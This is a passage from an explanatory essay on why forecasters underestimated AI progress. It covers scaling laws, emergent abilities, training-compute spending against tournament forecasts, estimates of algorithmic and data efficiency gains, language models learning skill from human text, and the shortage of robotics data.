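Until someone trained a large model, nobody could rule these possibilities out by argument. Gwern, also a longtime sceptic, suspected before GPT-3 that the curves were starting to bend and that further growth would be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion and stayed on the trend.

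In Gwern's account, DeepMind still rejected the strong version of the scaling hypothesis in 2020. It held a weaker version, in which researchers would have to find the right algorithm for each of the brain's main functions before scaling each one up. Gwern expected this to take another decade or two. He was guessing at DeepMind's beliefs from outside, but DeepMind had published nothing as large as GPT-3 at the time. OpenAI, which had less money and fewer staff, bet on one simple method.

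### Why abilities were harder to predict than loss

Loss was predictable, but forecasters still misjudged progress because nobody had a formula for predicting abilities from loss. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that this would happen in a model of that size.

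Part of the reason is that an important ability can have a tiny effect on average loss. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". One model understands pronouns and always writes "she", while another picks "he" or "she" at random. Any reader would notice the difference, but it changes the average error on that sentence by less than 0.02 bits per character, compared with a good model's total error of one or two bits.

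Chinchilla is a real example. DeepMind had earlier used about the same compute to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's loss is little more than 1% lower, but it scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU.

Some abilities also seemed to arrive suddenly. In 2022, 450 researchers published BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models. On most tasks, scores rose smoothly as models got larger, but on others they stayed near zero and then jumped, according to Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). Versions of GPT-3 failed at three-digit addition until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA failed until 68 billion. A paper published in August 2022 called such abilities "emergent" and argued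 that they were unpredictable.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied that the scoring rule could create these jumps. BIG-bench gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is $p^3$. As $p$ rises evenly from 30% to 60% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 22% to 73%. When the researchers gave partial credit for each correct digit, the jump in addition scores became a gradual improvement.

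Other researchers accepted the calculation but not the conclusion that emergence was an illusion. Jason Wei, one of the people who had reported emergent abilities, pointed out that in arithmetic only the right answer is useful. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the Stanford work didn't explain how to predict which scores would jump, or when. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic thought some jumps remained even with gradual scoring and single-step questions.

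The Stanford explanation works well for addition, and it shows that scores can jump without a sudden change inside the model. But it would have helped forecasters less than it seems, because they were predicting actual scores on benchmarks like MATH, where a nearly correct answer counts as wrong. To use the underlying smooth curve, they would have needed to know it existed, measure it on smaller models and work out how it translated into the final score.

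The Epoch Capabilities Index has since made overall progress easier to track by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, which averages out the jumps on individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models are trained to write out long intermediate work before answering. For models without this training, the trend is only 6 points a year. Extending the older trend would have underestimated this progress, so even a smooth index is a reliable guide to future progress only while developers keep using the same methods.

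### How much computation developers bought

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold. The figure of 3.6 in the comparison with Cotra's forecast is lower because estimates depend on the period and on which models count as leading.

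A developer can get more compute from faster chips, from more chips or by running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how much each contributed from 2018 onwards, when compute grew about 4.2 times a year:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 33% |

The three rates multiply to slightly less than 4.2 because some figures are missing for some models. More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together they increased computation by a factor of about 2.6 a year. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth differently but get almost the same result, attributing a factor of 1.5 a year to better hardware and 2.5 to larger investment. Roughly three quarters of the growth therefore came from developers paying for more chip time. Moore's law, the long-running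 improvement in computer chips, would have delivered only a small part of it.

GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, by Gwern's estimate. Sam Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, which put the most expensive known training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch counts only energy and a share of the hardware's price, so its estimate for GPT-4 is lower than Altman's figure. Epoch's estimates are also quite uncertain, because AI companies now reveal little about their largest runs.

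In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development, but Epoch AI estimates that only around $500 million of this went on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments and generating training data. Anthropic's total spending on computation, which includes running its models for customers, rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

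### What forecasters thought developers would pay

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the cost of the computation for the largest AI experiment in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, calculated the growth in spending that their answers implied. Cotra's 2020 forecast is the natural comparison.

| Forecasters | Cost of the largest run | Expected growth after that |
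|---|---|---|
| Cotra | $1 billion in 2025 | Doubling every two years at first |
| Superforecasters | $35 million in 2024 | 6–11% a year |
| Tournament experts | $60 million in 2024 | 6–20% a year |

The tournament's median forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030 ranged from about $100 million to $180 million. GPT-4 came out less than five months after the tournament closed, and by Altman's account it had already cost as much as the lower figure. By July 2026, the most expensive run had exceeded the whole range, according to Epoch AI's narrower estimates. At the superforecasters' growth rate, spending would have reached only about $300 million by 2050.

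Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was perhaps two or three times too high, while the superforecasters' forecast was about ten times too low. In 2022, Cotra lowered her estimate of the chance that a $1 billion run would happen by 2025.

The two forecasts came from different methods. Cotra asked how much a company would pay for a model that could transform the economy, and worked backwards from there. Many tournament participants started from the cost of recent projects and added a modest amount. Their written explanations, which Hadshar quotes, include several sensible observations from 2022:

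- The cost of the largest runs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for a few years.
- OpenAI had reported in 2018 that compute for the largest runs was doubling about every three and a half months, and continuing at that rate would soon have cost more than any company could afford.
- Meta and Google were cutting their budgets.
- Chinchilla had shown that models needed far more text, which might be hard to find, so one team expected that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla".
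- Cheaper chips and better methods would let developers get the same results for less money.

Another participant wondered whether the recent spending had been "just researchers showing off". These arguments explain why costs might have stopped rising, but most of them depend on the current results being good enough. If a better model is worth much more, a company that can train more cheaply has a reason to train a larger model for the same money. The forecasters were right that the trend from 2018 could not last, but they predicted almost no growth, even though many rates in between were possible.

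The error mattered a lot for longer forecasts. With the superforecasters' figures for spending, hardware prices and efficiency, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI instead of 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The biggest reason for the difference was the superforecasters' forecast of slow growth in spending. They expected faster progress in efficiency than Cotra did, although they were asked about image classifiers.

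### How results attracted money

Steady returns made large training runs easier to fund. Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, so a failed run would be very expensive. A scaling law let them estimate the large model's loss by training a series of small ones before buying the chips. They couldn't tell investors exactly what the model would be able to do, but they could show that it was unlikely to be worse than the last one.

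OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by donations, which could not cover the rising cost of compute, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Gwern described the plan in 2020 as a "virtuous cycle", in which capable models bring in funding, which pays for more compute and more capable models. By 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised billions of dollars and had partnerships with Microsoft and Google, respectively.

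The timing of chip purchases fits this explanation. In 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes the faster growth in compute at Anthropic and OpenAI to their revenue and funding, and says the industry's investment in AI equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year.

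Forecasters who expected modest results had reason to expect modest spending too, and both errors made their forecasts too low. Spending also depended on customers. If GPT-3 and ChatGPT had followed the same scaling law but nobody had wanted to use them, investors would probably have provided far less money than they do today.

### Whether returns or spending surprised people more

Before 2020, the steady returns surprised researchers more than the rising spending did. Bengio's doubts in 2014 were about what more computing power could achieve, and even Gwern expected the gains to fade sooner than they did. After GPT-3, the evidence that scale was working was public, and most of the mistaken forecasts came later. By then people were more wrong about spending than about returns. Gwern, who by 2020 was as enthusiastic about scaling as almost anyone, thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms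 race between AI developers.

By a rough calculation, the spending error could have put a forecaster about 20 months behind on compute in 2026. A forecaster who trusted the superforecasters would have expected that year's largest run to cost about a tenth of what it did, and so to use about a tenth of the compute. At fourfold growth a year, compute takes about 20 months to increase tenfold. With spending rising by 9% a year and chips improving by about 50%, the forecaster would also have expected compute to grow by a factor of only 1.6 a year, and so would have fallen another eight months behind each year.

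An error of two or three years could explain many of the misses on benchmarks like MMLU, but it is far too small to explain why researchers in December 2024 expected AI to need another thirty years to solve a Millennium problem. Cotra's forecast is further evidence that such an error isn't the full explanation, because she was nearly right about spending and still expected much slower progress than occurred.

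More computation is also a poor explanation for why progress sped up after September 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise more than twice as fast as before, while training compute for the largest language models stayed roughly on the trend it had followed since 2020.

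## Better training methods and better data

OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computation in 2019 to train GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. By early 2026, a program called nanochat could be used to train, for $73, a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. That is a 600-fold drop in cost in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes only about a sixfold drop to cheaper hardware. The rest came from better training methods, better data and more efficient use of the chips.

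Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. The name is a little misleading, because the standard measurements count any fall in the compute needed for a given result, whatever caused it.

Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Suppose an old method takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5, and a new method takes 2 × 10²⁰. The gain is 3. A developer who adopts the new method and still spends 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP should get a model that would have taken 18 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the old one. This last step assumes that the gain is still 3 for the larger model, which is questionable.

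### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used results from about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The results were losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The team took the scaling law of Hoffmann's group, left out the minimum loss, and added the year of publication, $Y$:

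$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $Y_0$ is a reference year. The new constants $a$ and $b$ describe how much the loss falls each year if model size and data stay the same. The yearly growth in how efficiently models use data is $b/\beta$, and for parameters it is $a/\alpha$.

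The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, efficiency would have grown about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more than efficiency did.

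Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to tell how much of their advantage comes from better methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that developers' own choices make this harder. A company with unusually good methods might train on more data, because it also has the engineers to collect it, or on less, because it can beat its competitors anyway. Either way, the amount of data is related to the quality of the methods, but the formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could be estimated as 16.5% if developers with better methods used more data, or 93% if they used less.

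Theory doesn't show which pattern is more common, but one comparison suggests that the 2024 estimate was much too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed give a $\beta$ of about 0.37, but the historical data gave about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is $b/\beta$, a $\beta$ nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast.

Whitfill offers this correction only as a first pass, and it is hard to believe in full. If it applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed would have halved only every six years, but Hernandez and Brown measured a 61-fold saving in translation over three years.

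A better approach is to look at models that one developer trained in the same way at several sizes, since their differences mostly reflect compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with three generations of Meta's Llama models. They had first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using scores from 38 benchmarks, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then fitted

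$$S = k \ln C + q$$

where $S$ is a model's capability, $C$ is its training compute and $q$ is the quality of the methods and data. The Llama models gave an average $k$ of 0.168. Among leading models, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

This estimate is also very uncertain. The first two Llama generations gave factors of about 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gave about 20, and the team could not explain why. The full range was 1 to 50. Each generation had only four models, so the slope that determines the estimate is based on only twelve models, all from one company.

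*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Improvements shared by the whole field raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold in about two years. Differences between developers could be larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Models from the same developer could also differ in efficiency by a factor of about 40. These differences support Whitfill's objection to treating all developers in a given year as equally efficient.

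Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute, which probably overstates its share of recent progress. The best model in their earliest period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4, which had used far more compute, was already out. Measured from Llama 2, compute grew almost 5,000-fold in about two years, whereas the usual fivefold growth a year would have given about 25-fold.

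In February 2026 Epoch AI reviewed these and other estimates and guessed that efficiency was growing about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50 times. This guess includes the later stages of training, which the 2024 estimate left out. Epoch AI called the evidence "pretty shoddy", but rapid progress is believable because OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU.

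### Retraining models with older methods

Data on past models can't show which inventions mattered, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

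| Newer choice | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of basic gradient descent | Adapts the step size to each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | How the network represents the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | The function that artificial neurons apply to their inputs | 1.17 |
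| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the step size changes during training | Under 1.05 |

These gains overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55, but restoring all four older components at once raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. With the move from LSTMs to transformers included, the multiplied gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

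Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts. Someone who judged the modern engine by this test would overestimate how much it had improved the car.

Some improvements are hard to test in tiny networks, so the team took estimates from other research. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, might multiply the gain by 2, better data by 3, and better ways of cutting text into tokens by 1.6. Multiplying these by the measured factor of 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76-fold. If the true gain was 22,000-fold, a factor of about 290 is unexplained.

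The missing gain could come from improvements that become more valuable as compute grows. To test this, the team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. As training compute $C$ increased, the loss above its minimum fell in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs, $C^{-0.093}$ for modern transformers, and almost the same, $C^{-0.089}$, for transformers with the older components.

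If two methods have the same exponent, the gain from switching is the same at every scale. LSTMs and transformers have different exponents, so the gain depends on the compute used to train the LSTM:

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The advantage was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one. Extending the lines to 2017 compute levels gives an advantage of about 77.

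The other improvement whose benefit grows with scale is the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Gundlach's team calculated its effect from the published scaling laws instead of training new models. The 2020 advice from Kaplan's team was nearly as good for models of the size they had tested, but following it wasted more and more compute as models grew.

The team then extended all these results to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The shares below are logarithmic because gains multiply. For example, if two tenfold gains produce a hundredfold gain, each has a share of one half.

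| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 balance of size and data | 352 | 72% |
| Corrected balance of size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the reconstructed total, but this ratio understates the gap because Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012, while the 22,000 covers only 2014 to 2023. Halving every eight months for eleven years would give a gain of more than 90,000.

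The larger problem is how far the team had to extrapolate. A 2023 training run used roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM in the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000, even if the curves still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two large changes would still account for most of the gain. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned transformers.

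### Progress that needed more compute

If these results are right, part of what researchers measured as algorithmic progress came from more compute. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer, developers would still have trained larger models every year, and the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would have kept growing. Anyone comparing new models with LSTMs would have recorded steady algorithmic progress, even though the methods had not changed.

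The choice of baseline can determine whether there is any measured progress at all. In the team's reconstruction, the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2-fold, which counts as no progress. For someone with only 10¹⁶ FLOP of compute, methods might have improved about 20-fold in total, less than chips improved over a decade.

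This affects the earlier judgement of Cotra's forecast, because her assumption about efficiency may have been reasonable for pretraining methods alone. She measured compute relative to the methods of 2020, which already included the transformer. Without the move from LSTMs to transformers, the reconstruction gives only about a 10-fold gain by 2023. Over the six years since the transformer's invention, that is about 1.5-fold a year, much closer to the 1.3 she assumed than to the 3.0 in Alexander's comparison. If she was badly wrong about efficiency, most of the error must come from data, later stages of training or methods that the experiments missed.

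There is some evidence of missing methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that put the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at factors of 7 and 20, and both found that the gain grows with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs to transformers can't explain this. But training time also falls when programmers use chips more efficiently, which doesn't reduce the number of operations. Programmers also compete to speed up the training of small models like GPT-2, so progress there may be unusually fast.

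Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reading of the Gundlach results, in which researchers developed methods suited to large training runs because compute was growing. Companies that expected to have more chips each year had a reason to look for such methods and could test them. If compute had stayed the same, researchers might instead have tried to get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

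Some details support this reading. According to Epoch AI, one of the people who trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large. A company training huge models would drop such ideas, though they might be useful to someone with less compute. Mertens and colleagues also found rapid progress in smaller models. The compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Better methods for small training runs were evidently possible, although some of these models may have learned from the output of larger ones.

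On one reading, methods would have improved much more slowly without more compute, and on the other they would have developed in a different direction. On both readings, the growth in compute helped determine which methods succeeded, so rising spending and better methods were not independent surprises.

### Better data

The experiments with LSTMs and transformers all used the same training text, but developers changed theirs a great deal. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are not very different. Epoch thinks better data explains much of the improvement, and credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view.

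Early developers trained mainly on ordinary web pages. Later developers filtered those pages heavily and added text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they wanted their model to do well. They also paid experts to write examples. Surge AI, one of the companies that supply such data, has had revenue of over $1 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 and performs far better, though it was also trained on much more text.

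AI companies' spending on data shows that they believe better data helps, but not how much it helps. Companies also pay for data to teach models something new, which is different from reaching the same ability with less compute.

Some of the most impressive gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. This apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first. Distillation helps explain why good models became cheap so quickly, but it explains less about how the best models got so good.

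An experiment published in September 2026 tested the effects of data and training methods separately. The researchers chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest came from a much larger part of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

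The researchers compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Loss would not have been a fair measure, because the models had learned from different kinds of text. The largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half as much as the 2017 transformer. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 300 million parameters.

At this scale, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12, and six years of better methods gave 3.7. Together they gave a gain of 15, or about 1.57-fold a year, which is well below the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. As in the Gundlach experiments, measuring improvements separately and then combining the results overstates their combined effect.

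This is the most direct public test of data against methods, but several features of it may favour data:

- A small model has little room for useless text, so careful filtering probably helps it more than a large one. Forethought cites research in which filtering became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all.
- The tests mostly ask questions in ordinary English, which suits filtered web pages. A 2020 collection that included patents, legal opinions and computer code did worse than the simpler one from 2019.
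- Many improvements in methods were meant to stop large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Such problems hardly arise in a small run, so solving them shows up as no gain at all.
- The researchers did little tuning beyond the step size, and some of the older recipes might have done better with more.

The experiment also left out text written by models and material from paid experts, so it could have underestimated how much data contributed at AI companies. Somewhat larger tests give mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of runs between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, though the developers of a newer collection reported a tenfold gain.

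The factor of 6.5 that the Gundlach reconstruction leaves unexplained is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what better data contributed to the abilities that surprised people. In an online discussion, one of the reconstruction's co-authors has since rejected the idea that data must account for this factor. Both the reconstruction and the estimate of 22,000 measure loss, and nobody understands well how loss relates to performance on useful tasks. Adding thousands of worked mathematics problems to the training text, for example, could make a model much better at mathematics without making it noticeably better at predicting Wikipedia articles.

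### What is known about the split

Whether better methods or better data contributed more depends on whether one measures loss or test scores. For loss, the best evidence points to a few changes in method, above all the transformer, which helped more as compute grew. For test scores, the 2026 experiment suggests that data contributed about two thirds of the logarithmic gain in small models after 2019. These results are compatible because the Gundlach experiments didn't vary the data, and the 2026 experiment covered only the period after the transformer had replaced the LSTM.

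In a 2024 analysis of historical models, Ho and colleagues found that models had improved more in how efficiently they used data than in how efficiently they used parameters. But they could not separate the effect of better text from that of better ways of learning from the same text, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result, as Epoch AI points out. Epoch leans towards data as the explanation for the year before its review, when models improved without much growth in training compute.

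Nobody has published a comparison of old and new data in models close to the size of GPT-4, which took about two million times as much compute as the largest runs in the 2026 experiment. It is reasonably safe to say that better methods and data together made training several times more efficient each year, and that a long series of new network designs was not the main reason. Any more precise breakdown of the gains for the leading models would be a guess.

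Efficiency gains of this size can put a forecast years behind, as they did Cotra's, but they are less useful for explaining the later forecasting errors in mathematics. Most measurements of these gains mainly reflect pretraining, partly because developers publish little about the compute they use in later stages, including the training that produces reasoning models.

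## Human text as a source of ready-made skill

Better methods and data reduced the computation needed to predict text, which mattered mainly because predicting text also taught models other skills. One explanation is that people had already written down much of what they know and how they reason. By learning to continue this writing, a model could pick up some of the same skill without anyone having to work out how a brain acquires it.

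The roboticist Sergey Levine suggests in his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) that language models may copy the results of human learning from text rather than learn about the world as people do. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". Text is a far cruder scan than the nanometre-scale images that whole brain emulation needs, but trillions of words of it were already online.

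### How predicting words can teach skill

Antikythera's *Transformers*, a book chapter on language models, gives the example of someone who drops a bowling ball on a violin and has to get "it" repaired. A Spanish translator must decide what "it" refers to, because the word for violin is masculine (*repararlo*) and the word for ball is feminine (*repararla*). The English grammar allows either, but a translator who knows that violins break more easily than bowling balls can tell that "it" is the violin. Google Translate correctly chooses *repararlo*.

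The same thing happens without any translation. Suppose a web page shows a program that multiplies 37 by 48, followed by its output. A model that can predict only that the answer has four digits must spread its probability over 9,000 numbers, which gives a total loss of 9.1 on the answer. A model that can multiply gives nearly all the probability to 1776, so its loss is close to zero. At the end of a detective story with six suspects, giving each suspect an equal probability of being the murderer results in a loss of 1.79. If the model uses the clues to give the murderer a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11. The last line of a proof also depends on the lines above it, so a model that tracks the steps will predict it better than one that has learned only how proofs tend to sound.

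During training, a language model lowers its loss most easily by learning spelling and grammar. After that, it can lower the loss further by learning a skill such as multiplication. Passages that require such a skill are rare and barely affect the average loss, but a model trains on so much text that it still processes many of them.

However, a model can predict many words correctly by using shortcuts instead of understanding the text. For example, it might name the least suspicious character as the murderer because detective stories often end that way. *Transformers* calls next-word prediction "AI complete", meaning that a perfect predictor would have to understand everything people write about, but no model predicts perfectly.

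Researchers have found models taking such shortcuts. In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding steps were the same. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries* discusses a Harvard and MIT study in which a model predicted planets' orbits well without learning Newton's law of gravity.

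Some evidence also suggests that models learn about more than wording. Quanta Magazine describes a hypothesis from a team at MIT that language models and image models are coming to represent things in similar ways, because text and pictures reflect the same world. But a model could represent the world accurately and still reason about it badly. Learning to predict text could produce skill, but only tests can measure how much it has produced.

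### Command of language and the ability to think

A model could also learn to write well without learning to think well. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as using "are" rather than "is" after "the dogs in my bedroom". Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

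In humans, these abilities depend on different parts of the brain. The areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when people do arithmetic, reason logically or read computer programs. Some people who have lost almost all their language to severe brain damage can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

Mahowald and colleagues concluded that models had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English, meaning knowledge of its rules and patterns. Few people in the field had predicted this, and many linguists had thought that learning grammar required built-in knowledge of language. Functional competence, the ability to use language in the world, was still patchy, and extra training text improved it less reliably. The researchers argued that predicting words could teach a model formal competence but not necessarily functional competence, and pointed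 out that developers had begun adding other kinds of training.

The judgement that reasoning was patchy was soon out of date, at least for mathematics, where models went from struggling with high-school problems to solving Millennium problems in little more than two years. The claim about word prediction has held up better, because these models also had a great deal of further training, and their success does not show that prediction alone would have been enough. Mahowald and colleagues had also allowed that models could learn many kinds of thinking from text, since people express so much of their thinking in words. Anyone who expected fluent models to remain poor at reasoning underestimated how much models could learn this way.

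### Robots and cars

If recorded human skill was so important, progress should be faster in fields with more records of it. People have published enormous amounts of prose, code and mathematics, but almost no records of their muscle activity during physical tasks such as folding a towel. This fits the 2016 survey, in which researchers expected progress in robotics sooner than it came. It fits their similar mistake about games less well, because a computer can generate as much practice at a game as needed.

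In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large model, while the largest reported set of suitable robot data lasted about one year. A robot needs video matched with the exact movements of its motors. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably recover precise finger movements from it.

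Robot companies have since collected much more. According to The Robot Report, the start-up Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model, released in April 2026, on half a million hours of real-world data. In July the Chinese company Xiaomi described *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a model trained on more than 100,000 hours. Krishnan writes in *Epicycles All The Way Down* that Teslas have driven 6 billion miles. The table converts these amounts into years of continuous recording, assuming the Teslas averaged 30 miles an hour.

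| Data | Years |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg) | 100,000 |
| Tesla driving (Krishnan) | 23,000 |
| GEN-1 (The Robot Report) | 57 |
| Parcel sorting by Ambi Robotics, over four years (Goldberg) | 22 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 11 |
| Largest general robot dataset in August 2025 (Goldberg) | 1 |

An hour of reading is hardly comparable to an hour of driving, so only the large differences mean much. Goldberg had calculated that collecting enough data for a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years at the 2025 rate. Within a year the largest dataset was more than fifty times as big, but it was still tiny compared with the supply of text.

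Robots improved as the data grew. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports a power law, like those for language models, that links the amount of training data to the error in predicting a robot's next action. The company said that GEN-0 was not good enough for commercial use. In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a successor that could copy a new task from a single demonstration lasting a few seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of demonstrations and a little extra training, it succeeded 83% of the time. The company compares GEN-1.5 with GPT-3, which could pick up language tasks from a few examples in 2020, and if the comparison is fair, robots are about six years behind language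 models.

The delay may have other causes. Robots are expensive, they break, they can hurt people, and they have attracted less money. Investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*), while the AI industry's yearly spending on equipment was approaching $1 trillion. But the founders of Dexory, a warehouse robot company, told Lichtenberg that the main problem was data.

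Comparing skills helps to show whether hardware or data is the main obstacle. Goldberg writes that simulations can teach robots to walk, fly and do backflips, but not to handle objects reliably, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes robots that learned to play football from more than 140 years of simulated matches, after drills based on human movement. A backflip is at least as hard on the machinery as folding a towel, so if hardware were the main obstacle, robots should not have mastered the backflip first. This supports the view that data is the bottleneck, though it also shows that the data need not come from people when a simulator is good enough.

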